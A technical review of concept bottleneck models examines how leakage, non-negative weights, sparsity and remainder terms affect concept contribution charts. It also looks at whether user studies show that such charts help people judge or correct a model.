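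The species-level concept labels used for training agree with the annotations of individual photographs in only about 82 per cent of cases. An encoder that predicted only what the annotators saw would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82 per cent. The independent model of Furby and colleagues reached 96.85 per cent. Saralajew and colleagues argue that an encoder can get so far above 82 per cent only by predicting what is typical of a species, including features that are not visible in the picture.

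They then limited how much of the image each concept activation could depend on. They fitted a linear label predictor without a bias to the activations to measure the species information in them.

| Largest region each activation can use | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
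| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels, joint training | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Much of the species information seems to come from outside the small region that a concept such as "grey bill" describes. The first four rows do not prove this, since smaller regions also make the concepts harder to recognise, and changing the network may have had other effects. The last row is more convincing. Joint training made the concepts less accurate but the species predictions more accurate, so the activations must have gained species information that was not in their concept labels.

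Restricting the region did not ensure that the encoder used the right one. With species-level labels, the strongest evidence was near the correct part for 80 per cent of head concepts but only 18 per cent of body concepts. The encoder often used the head to predict the colour or pattern of the body, wings and tail, because the head is a good indicator of the species. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59 per cent for head concepts and 46 per cent for body concepts, but those for tail and leg concepts stayed below 10 per cent.

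Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. A concept embedding model shows the user one score per concept but gives the label predictor a longer list of numbers. In such a model, the blurring lowered the scores by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases. A user could not have explained these changes from the scores.

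### Is leakage always bad?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign and often necessary, because real concept lists are rarely complete. If "scales" is missing from the list, for example, a model can recognise reptiles reliably only if that information reaches the label predictor in some other way. On the bird data, removing concepts hurt independently trained models the most, because their training leaves the least room for leakage. The paper proposes training models to predict well even after a user has corrected every concept, so that they keep the extra information without making corrections unreliable.

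*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts part of this argument. It considers controlled task leakage useful when the concepts are insufficient, but it considers leakage between concepts always undesirable.

This is a good defence of leaky models as predictors, but a weaker one of their contribution charts. If the activation for "striped wing" also carries information about scales, its bar combines the contributions of both under one name. It would be better to put the extra information in a separate term with no concept name, like the residual in Zhou and colleagues' decomposition. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding such a term in future work.

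Defenders can also point out that leakage is measurable. Parisini and colleagues score task leakage and leakage between concepts separately, and report that their scores predict how well models respond to corrections. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) generates artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage, so researchers can check a measure against a known answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied Parisini and colleagues' two scores to four types of model. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for task leakage and 0.012 for leakage between concepts, about half as much as a concept embedding model. An energy-based model scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore does not show that a model uses its concepts.

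Leakage scores can also miss the problem with the birds' heads, because they compare the activations with the concept labels. If every oriole has the label "yellow underparts", an encoder that recognises orioles by their heads and outputs exactly 1 for them has zero leakage, since its output contains no information beyond the label.

Rounding the activations to 0 or 1 has the same weakness. Parisini and colleagues say that an independently trained model with rounded activations cannot leak, which is true by their definition. But when Saralajew and colleagues rounded the activations of a jointly trained model with species-level labels, the species accuracy of a linear label predictor fell only from 69.0 to 68.5 per cent. It fell further, from 57.2 to 52.1 per cent, with labels for individual photographs.

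The penalty that Almudévar and colleagues used on the artificial scenes also reduces leakage on real photographs. They gave a model only some of the bird concepts and measured how much of the uncertainty about the rest its activations removed. The strongest penalty cut this share from 3.8 to 2.4 per cent, and species accuracy fell from 77.6 to 73.5 per cent. They don't regard the lower accuracy as a fault, because it means the predictions depend less on information outside the concepts.

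### What a contribution means when leakage remains

The contribution of 1.8 from yellow underparts still measures the effect of editing the activation, but not the effect of changing the bird's underparts. Measuring the second effect requires changing the image.

Suppose we blur the underparts and run the encoder again. If the activation falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the contribution falls from 1.8 to 0.4, so most of it depended on those pixels. If the activation falls only to 0.88, the contribution is still 1.76, so nearly all of it must come from somewhere else. Blurring an unrelated part of the same size shows whether the encoder reacts to any blur. The test can show that a bar has the wrong name, but not whether the encoder responds to the colour of the underparts or to something else about them.

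## Can models be built so that their contributions are easier to read?

Many of the problems with contribution charts come from the model rather than the chart. Some researchers have therefore built models that have no negative terms, use only a few concepts, or put whatever the concepts miss into a separate term. These designs make the sum easier to read but usually make the model somewhat less accurate. None of them ensures that an activation measures the concept it is named after.

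### Ruling out negative terms

A contribution is a weight times an activation, so it can be negative if either of them can.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduces LaBo, a method that makes all of the label predictor's weights positive. LaBo uses the language model GPT-3 to describe each label, turns the descriptions into short concepts, and uses CLIP to score how well each concept fits an image. It then passes the predictor's weights through a softmax. The paper describes a softmax across concepts, although its printed formula sums over labels. With a softmax across concepts, the Oriole's weights of 2, 1, 0.5 and −3 would become 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 and 0.004, so a blue crown would count for almost nothing instead of counting against the label. Like the positive-coefficient rule of Interpretable Basis Decomposition, LaBo does not completely rule out negative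 contributions, because CLIP's scores can in principle be negative.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) restricts the activations instead. Its text classifier, CB-LLM, sets negative activations to zero because their meaning is ambiguous. For example, a negative activation for "great acting" could mean that a film review does not mention the acting or that it calls the acting terrible. The weights can still be negative, so a concept that is present can lower a label's logit.

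PIP-Net, an image classifier, restricts both its concept scores and its weights. Its concepts are prototypes, visual patterns that the network learns without names. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), a softmax at each image location pushes that location to match a single prototype. The network keeps each prototype's strongest match, a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by a weight of zero or more. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) compares the result to a scoring sheet on which prototypes can only add evidence. An older design, ProtoPNet, also subtracted evidence. According to *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024), it connected each prototype to its own class with a weight of 1 and to the other classes with −0.5.

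*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents MM-CBM, a model that calculates one set of concept activations from the image and another from the label's name. It uses the second set as the weights instead of having fixed ones. The model sets negative values in both sets to zero, multiplies the two sets concept by concept, rescales the products and adds up the five largest.

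The table compares the accuracy of three of these models with that of classifiers without a concept layer. LaBo and MM-CBM are compared with a linear classifier on CLIP's features, and CB-LLM with a fine-tuned language model.

| Model and data | Concept model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo, 11 image datasets, one training image per label | 63.4% | 51.7% |
| LaBo, same datasets, all training images | 85.7% | 87.4% |
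| CB-LLM, film reviews | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| CB-LLM, Yelp reviews | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| MM-CBM, ImageNet | 81.9% | 83.9% |
| MM-CBM, birds (CUB) | 75.0% | 84.5% |

The differences are mostly small, but they combine the effect of ruling out negative values with that of adding a concept layer.

CB-LLM's accuracy also depends on a questionable training step. Its encoder learns from automatic scores of how similar each text is to each concept. Sun and colleagues correct these scores by setting a concept's score to zero in every text whose true label is not the one ChatGPT proposed the concept for. This raised accuracy on film reviews from 90.1 to 94.1 per cent. But a negative review can praise the acting, and the correction would train the encoder to output zero for "great acting" there. The activations therefore reflect the label as well as the concept, which makes leakage more likely.

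PIP-Net has a different weakness. *Personalized Interpretability* notes that users often find its prototypes unclear. A positive contribution from a prototype is not much help to users who can't tell what the prototype represents.

### Where the negative evidence goes

Banning negative weights need not reduce the accuracy of an ordinary softmax model whose activations cannot be negative, because we can add the same number to a concept's weight for every label without changing the probabilities. In the bird model, adding 0.5 to both striped-wing weights and 3 to both blue-crown weights leaves no negative weights. The logits rise to 3.7 and 2.95, but the Oriole's probability stays at 68 per cent.

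Evidence against a label then appears as evidence for other labels. The striped wing used to subtract 0.4 from the Tanager's logit. Now it adds nothing to the Tanager's logit and 1.2 to the Oriole's, so a chart for the Tanager alone would not show that the wing is evidence against that label.

With many labels, this rewriting needs many more nonzero weights. Suppose a model of 200 species uses a blue crown only to rule out the Oriole. One weight of −3 would become 199 weights of +3, and a model that also has to keep most of its weights at zero might leave out the blue crown instead. PIP-Net is one such model, since its training includes a term that favours using few prototypes per class (*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, 2025).

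Non-negative weights make it harder to show when a concept's absence counts as evidence. Hesse and colleagues' network recognised images without a green pixel partly through a negative connection from its green detector to the "no green" label. A non-negative version could instead connect that detector to the "green" label, and the red and blue detector to "no green". It could make the same predictions, but its chart for "no green" would show only red and blue pixels.

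The formulas for LaBo and PIP-Net have no bias term, so if none of the concepts is present, every label gets a score of zero. A model like this could recognise a healthy chest x-ray only by detecting something, such as clear lungs, and not from the lack of any sign of disease.

### Keeping only a few terms

Oikarinen and colleagues shorten their charts by making most weights exactly zero. They add an elastic-net penalty to the label error:

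penalty = λ [α Σ |w| + (1 − α) ½ Σ w²]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between absolute and squared weights. They use α = 0.99, so almost all of the penalty is on absolute values.

The absolute part of the penalty produces the zeros. Suppose the best value for a weight without a penalty is a, and changing it to w raises the error by ½(w − a)². With λ = 0.3, a purely squared penalty would shrink a weight of 1 to 0.77 and a weight of 0.2 to 0.15, while a purely absolute penalty would shrink them to 0.7 and 0. A squared penalty pulls less strongly as the weight approaches zero, but an absolute penalty pulls with the same strength, so a weight that reduces the error only slightly ends up at zero.

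Oikarinen and colleagues chose λ to leave 25 to 35 non-zero weights per label, even on ImageNet, where their model has 4,505 concepts. The table compares their model with a standard network and with a version of that network that has an equally sparse final layer but no added concepts.

| Images | Standard network | Sparse, no concepts | Sparse, with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
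| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| Birds (CUB) | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

The concept model scores 2 to 5 percentage points lower than the standard network. On three of the datasets, sparsity hurts performance more without concepts than with them, perhaps because one concept, such as "citrus fruit", is more useful by itself than one unnamed feature.

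Thirty terms are still too many for most charts, which often show only the top five. If five concepts contribute 0.4 each and the other 25 contribute 0.1 each, the five visible bars add up to 2.0 out of 4.5, or 44 per cent. If the 25 small contributions were negative instead, the total would be −0.5, although every visible bar would be positive. A sixth bar for "all other concepts" would show the combined contribution of those 25.

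Limiting the model itself to five concepts makes the list complete but lowers accuracy much more. In the *VLG-CBM* comparison, this limit cut the accuracy of Oikarinen and colleagues' method from 74.3 to 53.5 per cent on birds and from 72.0 to 60.3 per cent on ImageNet. LaBo loses more accuracy because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. With five concepts and the same CLIP features, Shi and colleagues report ImageNet accuracies of 24.3 per cent for LaBo, 52.9 per cent for Oikarinen and colleagues' method, and 70.5 per cent for MM-CBM.

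MM-CBM's five bars always add up to the full score, but each bar no longer shows the effect of removing its concept. If the largest product is 5 and the sixth largest is 1.9, removing the top concept brings the sixth into the sum. The total then falls by 3.1 instead of 5, even before the model rescales the products.

### Choosing concepts one at a time

A sparse final layer limits the concepts for each label, but the whole model may still have thousands. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, reduce the total:

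1. A sparse autoencoder extracts a large pool of unnamed concepts from an existing network.
2. An ordinary classifier on the same network, the teacher, makes predictions for the concept model to match.
3. In each round, the method finds the images where the selected concepts match the teacher worst, and the regions of those images that only the teacher relies on. From the concepts active there, it adds the one that best accounts for the remaining error.
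4. The final label predictor trains on random-length lists of concepts, always starting with the first one selected. It can then make a prediction from any number of them and stop once it is confident.
5. An automated system proposes names for the selected concepts, which Stammer and colleagues say a person should check.

Across six image datasets, AnyBottle used an average of 145 concepts and came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. On five of the six, it needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the whole pool. On news articles, it used 94 concepts and reached 90.4 per cent accuracy, the same as a classifier that used 31,477 concepts.

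Some tasks need more concepts than others. On three of the easier image datasets, 27 or fewer concepts were enough to reach 90 per cent of the model's own final accuracy. Classifying skin lesions needed 135 concepts to reach 90 per cent and more than twice as many to reach 98 per cent.

The number of concepts used also varies between images. AnyBottle needed two to identify one gorilla with more than 90 per cent confidence, but 14 to reach 95 per cent for a polar bear. A complete chart of the gorilla prediction would have just two bars, because the prediction used nothing else. But the model uses the concepts in the same order for every image, so it may stop before it reaches one that would have counted against its answer.

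Stammer and colleagues also warn that their method selects concepts to match the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the concept model will copy it. They expect shortcuts to be easier to spot in a short list of concepts.

### Reporting the remainder

Steerling-8B, the language model that the company Guide Labs describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, has a separate term for whatever its concepts miss. Just before its output layer, the model represents the text at each position as a list of 4,096 numbers, h. It splits this list into three parts:

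h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from 33,732 known concepts, which an automatic system labelled in the training text. Each concept has its own list of numbers, and k is the sum of these lists after multiplying each by the concept's activation. The second part, u, does the same for 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learned without labels. The remainder, ε, is whatever is left. The output layer is linear, so the logit of each token y splits in the same way:

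z_y = k · w_y + u · w_y + ε · w_y

In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute to any logit.

Negative contributions in this model can be accidental. When Guide Labs subtracted the concept for academic and commercial publishing, the logits of "problem" and "breakpoints" rose, because the concept happened to have negative weights for those unrelated tokens. To suppress a concept, the company therefore subtracts only its positive contributions.

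The three parts always add up exactly, because ε is defined as h − k − u. They would add up even if the activations were random, so the size of the remainder matters more than the exactness of the sum. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, reports that over 84 per cent of the contribution to each token comes from the concepts. The company's later technical report gives figures of 85.1 per cent after the main training run and 87.6 per cent after a second, shorter one. Guide Labs calculates the share as

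share = (|k · w_y| + |u · w_y|) / (|k · w_y| + |u · w_y| + |ε · w_y|)

and averages it over many predictions. Positive and negative contributions can cancel within k and within u before the formula takes absolute values, but not between them. Two invented tokens show what the share can hide:

| | Known | Discovered | Remainder | Logit | Share from concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 6 − 5 = 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 80% |
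| Token B | 10 | −9 | 1 | 2 | 95% |

For token A, the known concepts supply only 1 of the logit's 5 points. For token B, the remainder supplies half of the logit but only 5 per cent of the total in the formula.

The discovered concepts also make the share hard to interpret. Training pushes them to reproduce whatever the known concepts leave out, so they are partly a remainder themselves. In a test on a smaller model, storing the discovered concepts in a less compressed form raised the share from about 80 to 90 per cent, but the known concepts did not match their names any better. A high share therefore does not mean that people can read most of the prediction.

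Removing the remainder would make the share 100 per cent by construction. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described an earlier design that did this, and found little difference in benchmark accuracy between models with and without the concept layer. But when Guide Labs trained a smaller version of Steerling-8B without the remainder, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off at about 31 per cent instead of 36, so the company kept the remainder.

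The full model averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size ranged from 48.2 to 67.3 per cent. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the comparison cannot show how much the concept layer reduces accuracy.

### Do the concepts do the work?

An online forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

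The arithmetic partly supports this objection. Because k, u and ε always add up to h, the finished model produces the same logits as it would if it skipped the concept layer. Setting a concept's activation to zero changes the logits only if ε keeps its old value, because recalculating the remainder ε would cancel the change.

Removing the remainder is a better test. When Guide Labs removed it from the finished model, scores on several benchmarks changed only slightly. The known and discovered concepts together therefore carry most of the information needed for those tasks, probably because the company randomly dropped parts of the remainder during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

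This still does not show that the known concepts match their names. Guide Labs asked a language model to rate how well the name of each concept in a random sample of the known concepts matched the tokens that the concept promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. In a smaller model, the rating reached about 3.7 when training used the true concept labels in place of the model's own activations at least half of the time, but it stalled near 2.6 when training gradually stopped using the true labels. This suggests that training a model to predict text can weaken the match between concepts and their names.

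Guide Labs acknowledges leakage and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. A small remainder does not rule out leakage, because the hidden gender information would count towards the share from concepts.

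## Do the scores help people judge or correct a model?

If the encoder gets a concept wrong, a person can correct its activation, and the label predictor then recalculates the label. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) puts the time needed at about 0.7 seconds per concept, so checking all 112 bird concepts would take about 78 seconds per photograph. The paper tests several ways of choosing which concepts to check first.

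### Which concept to check first

One criterion ranks concepts by contribution:

score_j = Σ_k |c_j × ∂z_k/∂c_j|

In a linear label predictor, this is the sum of the concept's contributions to every label, ignoring their signs.

A second criterion ranks concepts by uncertainty, 1/|c_j − 0.5|, so concepts with probabilities nearest 0.5 come first. A third ranks them by expected change, which is how far the label probabilities would move on average if the concept's activation were set to 0 or 1. The average weights the two outcomes by the encoder's probability for the concept, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the label probabilities don't change.

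In the worked example with the Oriole and the Tanager, the three criteria disagree:

| Concept | Activation | Contribution | Uncertainty | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow underparts | 0.9 | 4.05 | 2.5 | 0.002 |
| Striped wing | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.043 |
| Grey bill | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Blue crown | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0 |

The striped wing is the only concept whose correction could change the answer. If the wing turned out to be plain, the Tanager's probability would rise to 61 per cent. Only the expected-change criterion ranks the wing first. The contribution criterion ranks the yellow underparts first, although they have large weights for both labels and do little to separate them. It also gives a low score to any activation near zero, so a person using it would rarely check for a feature that the encoder had missed.

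On the bird data, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first. After 20 corrections, the error had fallen by less than 4 percentage points with random order and by more than 16 with uncertainty order. Shin and colleagues report that their criteria for ordering corrections, including contribution, beat random order in almost all of these tests.

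The contribution criterion lost its advantage when each check covered a whole group of related concepts, such as all the wing colours. Checking groups in order of uncertainty halved the error after 7 of the 28 groups, compared with 11 in random order. Checking them in order of contribution did no better than random. Shin and colleagues suspect that averaging the scores within a group loses information. On artificial data, the contribution criterion worked best when most concepts were absent, because a few concepts then determined each prediction.

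Expected change takes more computation, but the extra time hardly matters for a linear layer. With 112 concepts, it needs 226 passes through the label predictor, which take about 7 milliseconds in total at the speed Shin and colleagues measured. A person needs a hundred times as long to check one concept.

All these corrections came from the datasets' labels rather than from people, yet they could still increase a model's error. A common practice is to set the concepts for a bird's body part to zero when that part isn't visible. Shin and colleagues tried this on photographs for which the encoder had predicted every concept correctly, and the error rose to more than seven times its original value. On SkinCon, a set of skin photographs, corrections increased the error of sequentially and jointly trained models regardless of the order in which concepts were corrected. Leakage is one possible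 reason, since a correction also erases the leaked information.

### Changing the model itself

Correcting one photograph leaves the model as it was, so the same mistake can come back. Oikarinen and colleagues tried editing the weights instead. They looked for wrong predictions whose activations seemed right, and picked a concept that should have separated the two labels. They then raised its weight for the correct label and lowered its weight for the wrong one by the same amount:

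change in weight = (gap between the logits + a small margin) / (2 × activation)

In one edit, the researchers chose the concept "made of rope or string" to correct a hamper that the model had labelled a shopping basket. Five such edits changed 10 weights, corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy on ImageNet from 71.98 to 72.02 per cent. The researchers made the edits themselves using the signed contributions, so this is evidence that experts on the model can correct it, but not that its users can.

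Enouen and Galhotra asked six people to mark concepts that a model should not use. The participants judged each concept by its name or by image patches that strongly activated it, without seeing any contributions. The study used two models, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM. Post-hoc CBM scores named concepts with CLIP and passes these scores to a linear layer.

Their method, CBDebug, removes the marked concepts and then retrains the model so that it does not find the same shortcut again:

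1. It records how strongly each training image activates the removed concepts.
2. It gives more weight to images that break the usual link between those concepts and the label, such as a waterbird on grass.
3. It mixes pictures of the unwanted concepts into images that follow the usual link, and retrains on the result.

The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group of images, such as one type of bird on an unusual background.

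| Model and data | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Deleting the bad concepts made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra think this happened because it had only 10 to 30 concepts and had relied on the shortcut instead of the useful ones. After the participants removed concepts such as "beach" and "forest", ordinary retraining brought the shortcut back through "water" and "bamboo".

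CBDebug did better in all four rows, but its results varied widely. The 51.9 per cent figure has a standard deviation of 16.2 points across the six sessions. When a language model marked the concepts instead of a person, the scores were 58.3 per cent on the same test and 87.5 per cent on MetaShift, so the gains do not depend on human judgement.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, use the scores to choose which concepts to remove, without human input. They build a linear concept model that imitates an ordinary image classifier on the labels it most often confuses. For each label, they add up how much each concept lowers the label's score when the label is correct and how much it raises that score when the model wrongly predicts the label. They then set the weights of the worst concepts to zero and train the original classifier to match the edited model.

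For the linear layer, the formula gives w_kj c_j², which is the contribution w_kj c_j multiplied by the activation c_j again. The score therefore always has the same sign as the weight, so it doesn't distinguish a present concept from one with a negative activation.

The table shows the classifier's accuracy before and after, along with a version that removed random concepts.

| Classifier and images | Before | Random concepts removed | Harmful concepts removed |
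|---|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50, flowers | 94.28% | 94.72% | 95.36% |
| NFResNet50, birds | 62.41% | 62.51% | 62.67% |
| NFResNet50, aircraft | 64.63% | 64.75% | 64.94% |
| ViT-Small, flowers | 97.24% | 97.81% | 98.20% |
| ViT-Small, birds | 74.75% | 75.23% | 75.39% |
| ViT-Small, aircraft | 69.88% | 69.97% | 70.94% |

Removing random concepts helped every time, so part of the gain comes from the rest of the procedure. Choosing concepts by their scores added a small but consistent benefit, averaging 0.42 percentage points.

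Xiong and colleagues also showed 30 volunteers example images with the name of a removed concept. The volunteers rated the concept as a cue for the true label, for the false label and for both, and all three average ratings were above the midpoint. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the removed concepts are the ones that mislead people too. But they did not ask the volunteers to rate any concepts that the method had kept, or test whether the removed ones led the volunteers to a wrong answer.

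### Which explanations people find reasonable

Zhou and colleagues tested Interpretable Basis Decomposition with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw two explanations of the same scene prediction, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", and rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. Each explanation had up to four copies of the picture with the important regions highlighted, and these could be labeled with concept names. Zhou and colleagues don't mention signs or percentages in their description of the display.

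For each network and each pair of methods, at least 40 workers made 200 comparisons. On average, they preferred the concept explanations to plain heatmaps and to explanations based on single units of the network. In a second experiment, workers compared two robots that used the same kind of explanation but ran on different networks. Workers could tell from a single picture that ResNet-50 was more trustworthy than each of three weaker networks, even though the two networks being compared had given the same answer. Concept explanations were about as useful for this as Grad-CAM heatmaps, or slightly better.

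The second experiment is the better test because it has a right answer. In the first, workers could call an explanation "reasonable" merely because it matched what they expected, even when most of the score was in the residual.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two studies on the same website. In the first, workers looked at the ten images that most activated each of the model's ImageNet concepts and rated how well the concept's name fit them. The average rating was 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for automatically named units in an ordinary network. Four of the researchers repeated the task on a sample without knowing which model was which. Their average ratings were lower, at 3.66 and 3.30, but the gap was similar.

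The second study compared explanations of 350 correct predictions, and three workers rated each comparison. About 65 per cent of the ratings favoured the concept model over an ordinary network. After the researchers dropped workers who had contradicted themselves, 74 per cent favoured it over the network with a dense final layer and 79 per cent favoured it over the one with a sparse final layer.

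Workers saw only the names of the five concepts that contributed most, without the bars or their sizes. The researchers showed only concepts with a positive activation and a positive weight "to avoid confusion". The study therefore supports the choice of concepts, but it does not show whether people understand a contribution chart.

It also found that workers had almost no preference between sparse and dense versions of the concept model. The top five concepts are often similar in both, but they account for 60 to 70 per cent of a sparse model's decision and only a few per cent of a dense model's. Workers were not shown these percentages, so they could not notice the difference.

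### Whether people make better decisions

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) measured decisions instead of preferences in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise each diagnosed ten skin images, and 104 other people played blackjack with a model suggesting moves. Depending on their group, participants saw the model's concept predictions and could change them with sliders. They did not see contributions, and the label predictors were not linear.

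The seven of the twelve experts who used the sliders were right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for the others. On images where experts changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent on the rest. The model was right on 70 per cent of the images, so Furby and colleagues suggest that the sliders helped experts trust it about as much as its accuracy warranted. But experts may have used the sliders because they already doubted the diagnosis.

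In blackjack, agreement with the model rose instead, from 77.1 per cent without changes to 86.7 per cent with them. But the second figure counts a match with any move the model suggested before or after the changes. Agreement with the model's final suggestion alone was 83.3 per cent. Accuracy did not rise significantly among players who used the sliders.

Seeing the concepts did seem to help. Players who saw them without sliders made the right move 91.0 per cent of the time with the more accurate model, against 84.6 per cent for players who saw only its suggestions. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4 and 78.1 per cent. The combined difference had a p-value of 0.042, but the test was one-tailed, meaning it could only detect an improvement. With 13 players in each group, this is weak evidence.

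Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a much larger test with 705 participants and a linear label predictor. In one study, people had to spot fraudulent emails, and in the other, they had to tell two species of sparrow apart. The model used six concepts for each task and was right on eight of the ten items each person saw. Participants saw each concept as a box, blue if the model detected it and grey if not, but they saw no weights or contributions.

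| What participants had | Emails, correct | Sparrows, correct |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, participants with any of the three kinds of help did better than those with none, and the three groups did not differ significantly from each other. But the concepts helped when the model was wrong. Participants who saw them but couldn't change them were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the label. For sparrows, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than participants without help, but neither did significantly better than the group with only the label.

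People mostly changed the concepts that needed changing. In the sparrow study, they changed 33 per cent of the wrong concepts and 5 per cent of the correct ones. They were right on 88 per cent of the photographs where they had changed something and 79 per cent of the others. For emails, where some concepts were vaguer, such as "time pressure", changing concepts made no difference to how often people were right.

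About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Without them, the interactive sparrow group reached 86 per cent, significantly higher than the label-only group (p = 0.049). Those who remained may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference in the email study.

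They conclude that concepts help when a task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people actively use them. This is plausible, but it rests on two tasks that differed in several ways. Conditions in the sparrow study also favored the concepts, because the researchers chose photographs in which all six were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand.

### Signed and unsigned charts

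None of these user studies, as their papers describe them, showed participants a signed contribution or a contribution percentage. A non-exhaustive search found no experiments comparing signed with unsigned displays of concept contributions. It is therefore still unclear whether a minus sign helps or confuses people.

The closest evidence comes from explanations based on other kinds of input. *EUCA* (2021), a study of how to explain AI to non-experts, showed participants bar charts of how much each feature mattered. They all understood the charts intuitively, but some assumed that the features caused the outcome or were unrelated to one another. Someone who read the yellow belly's negative bar that way would conclude that a yellow belly makes a bird less likely to be an Oriole.

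*Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) studied words that count in an unexpected direction when a model classifies a text's sentiment. Without help, participants judged the direction correctly only half the time. Showing them how often the word appeared with each label improved their judgements, but they still struggled to think of situations in which the word would make sense as evidence. Concrete explanations helped with that. People could likewise learn from a minus sign on a concept's bar which way the concept counts, but still be unable to say why.
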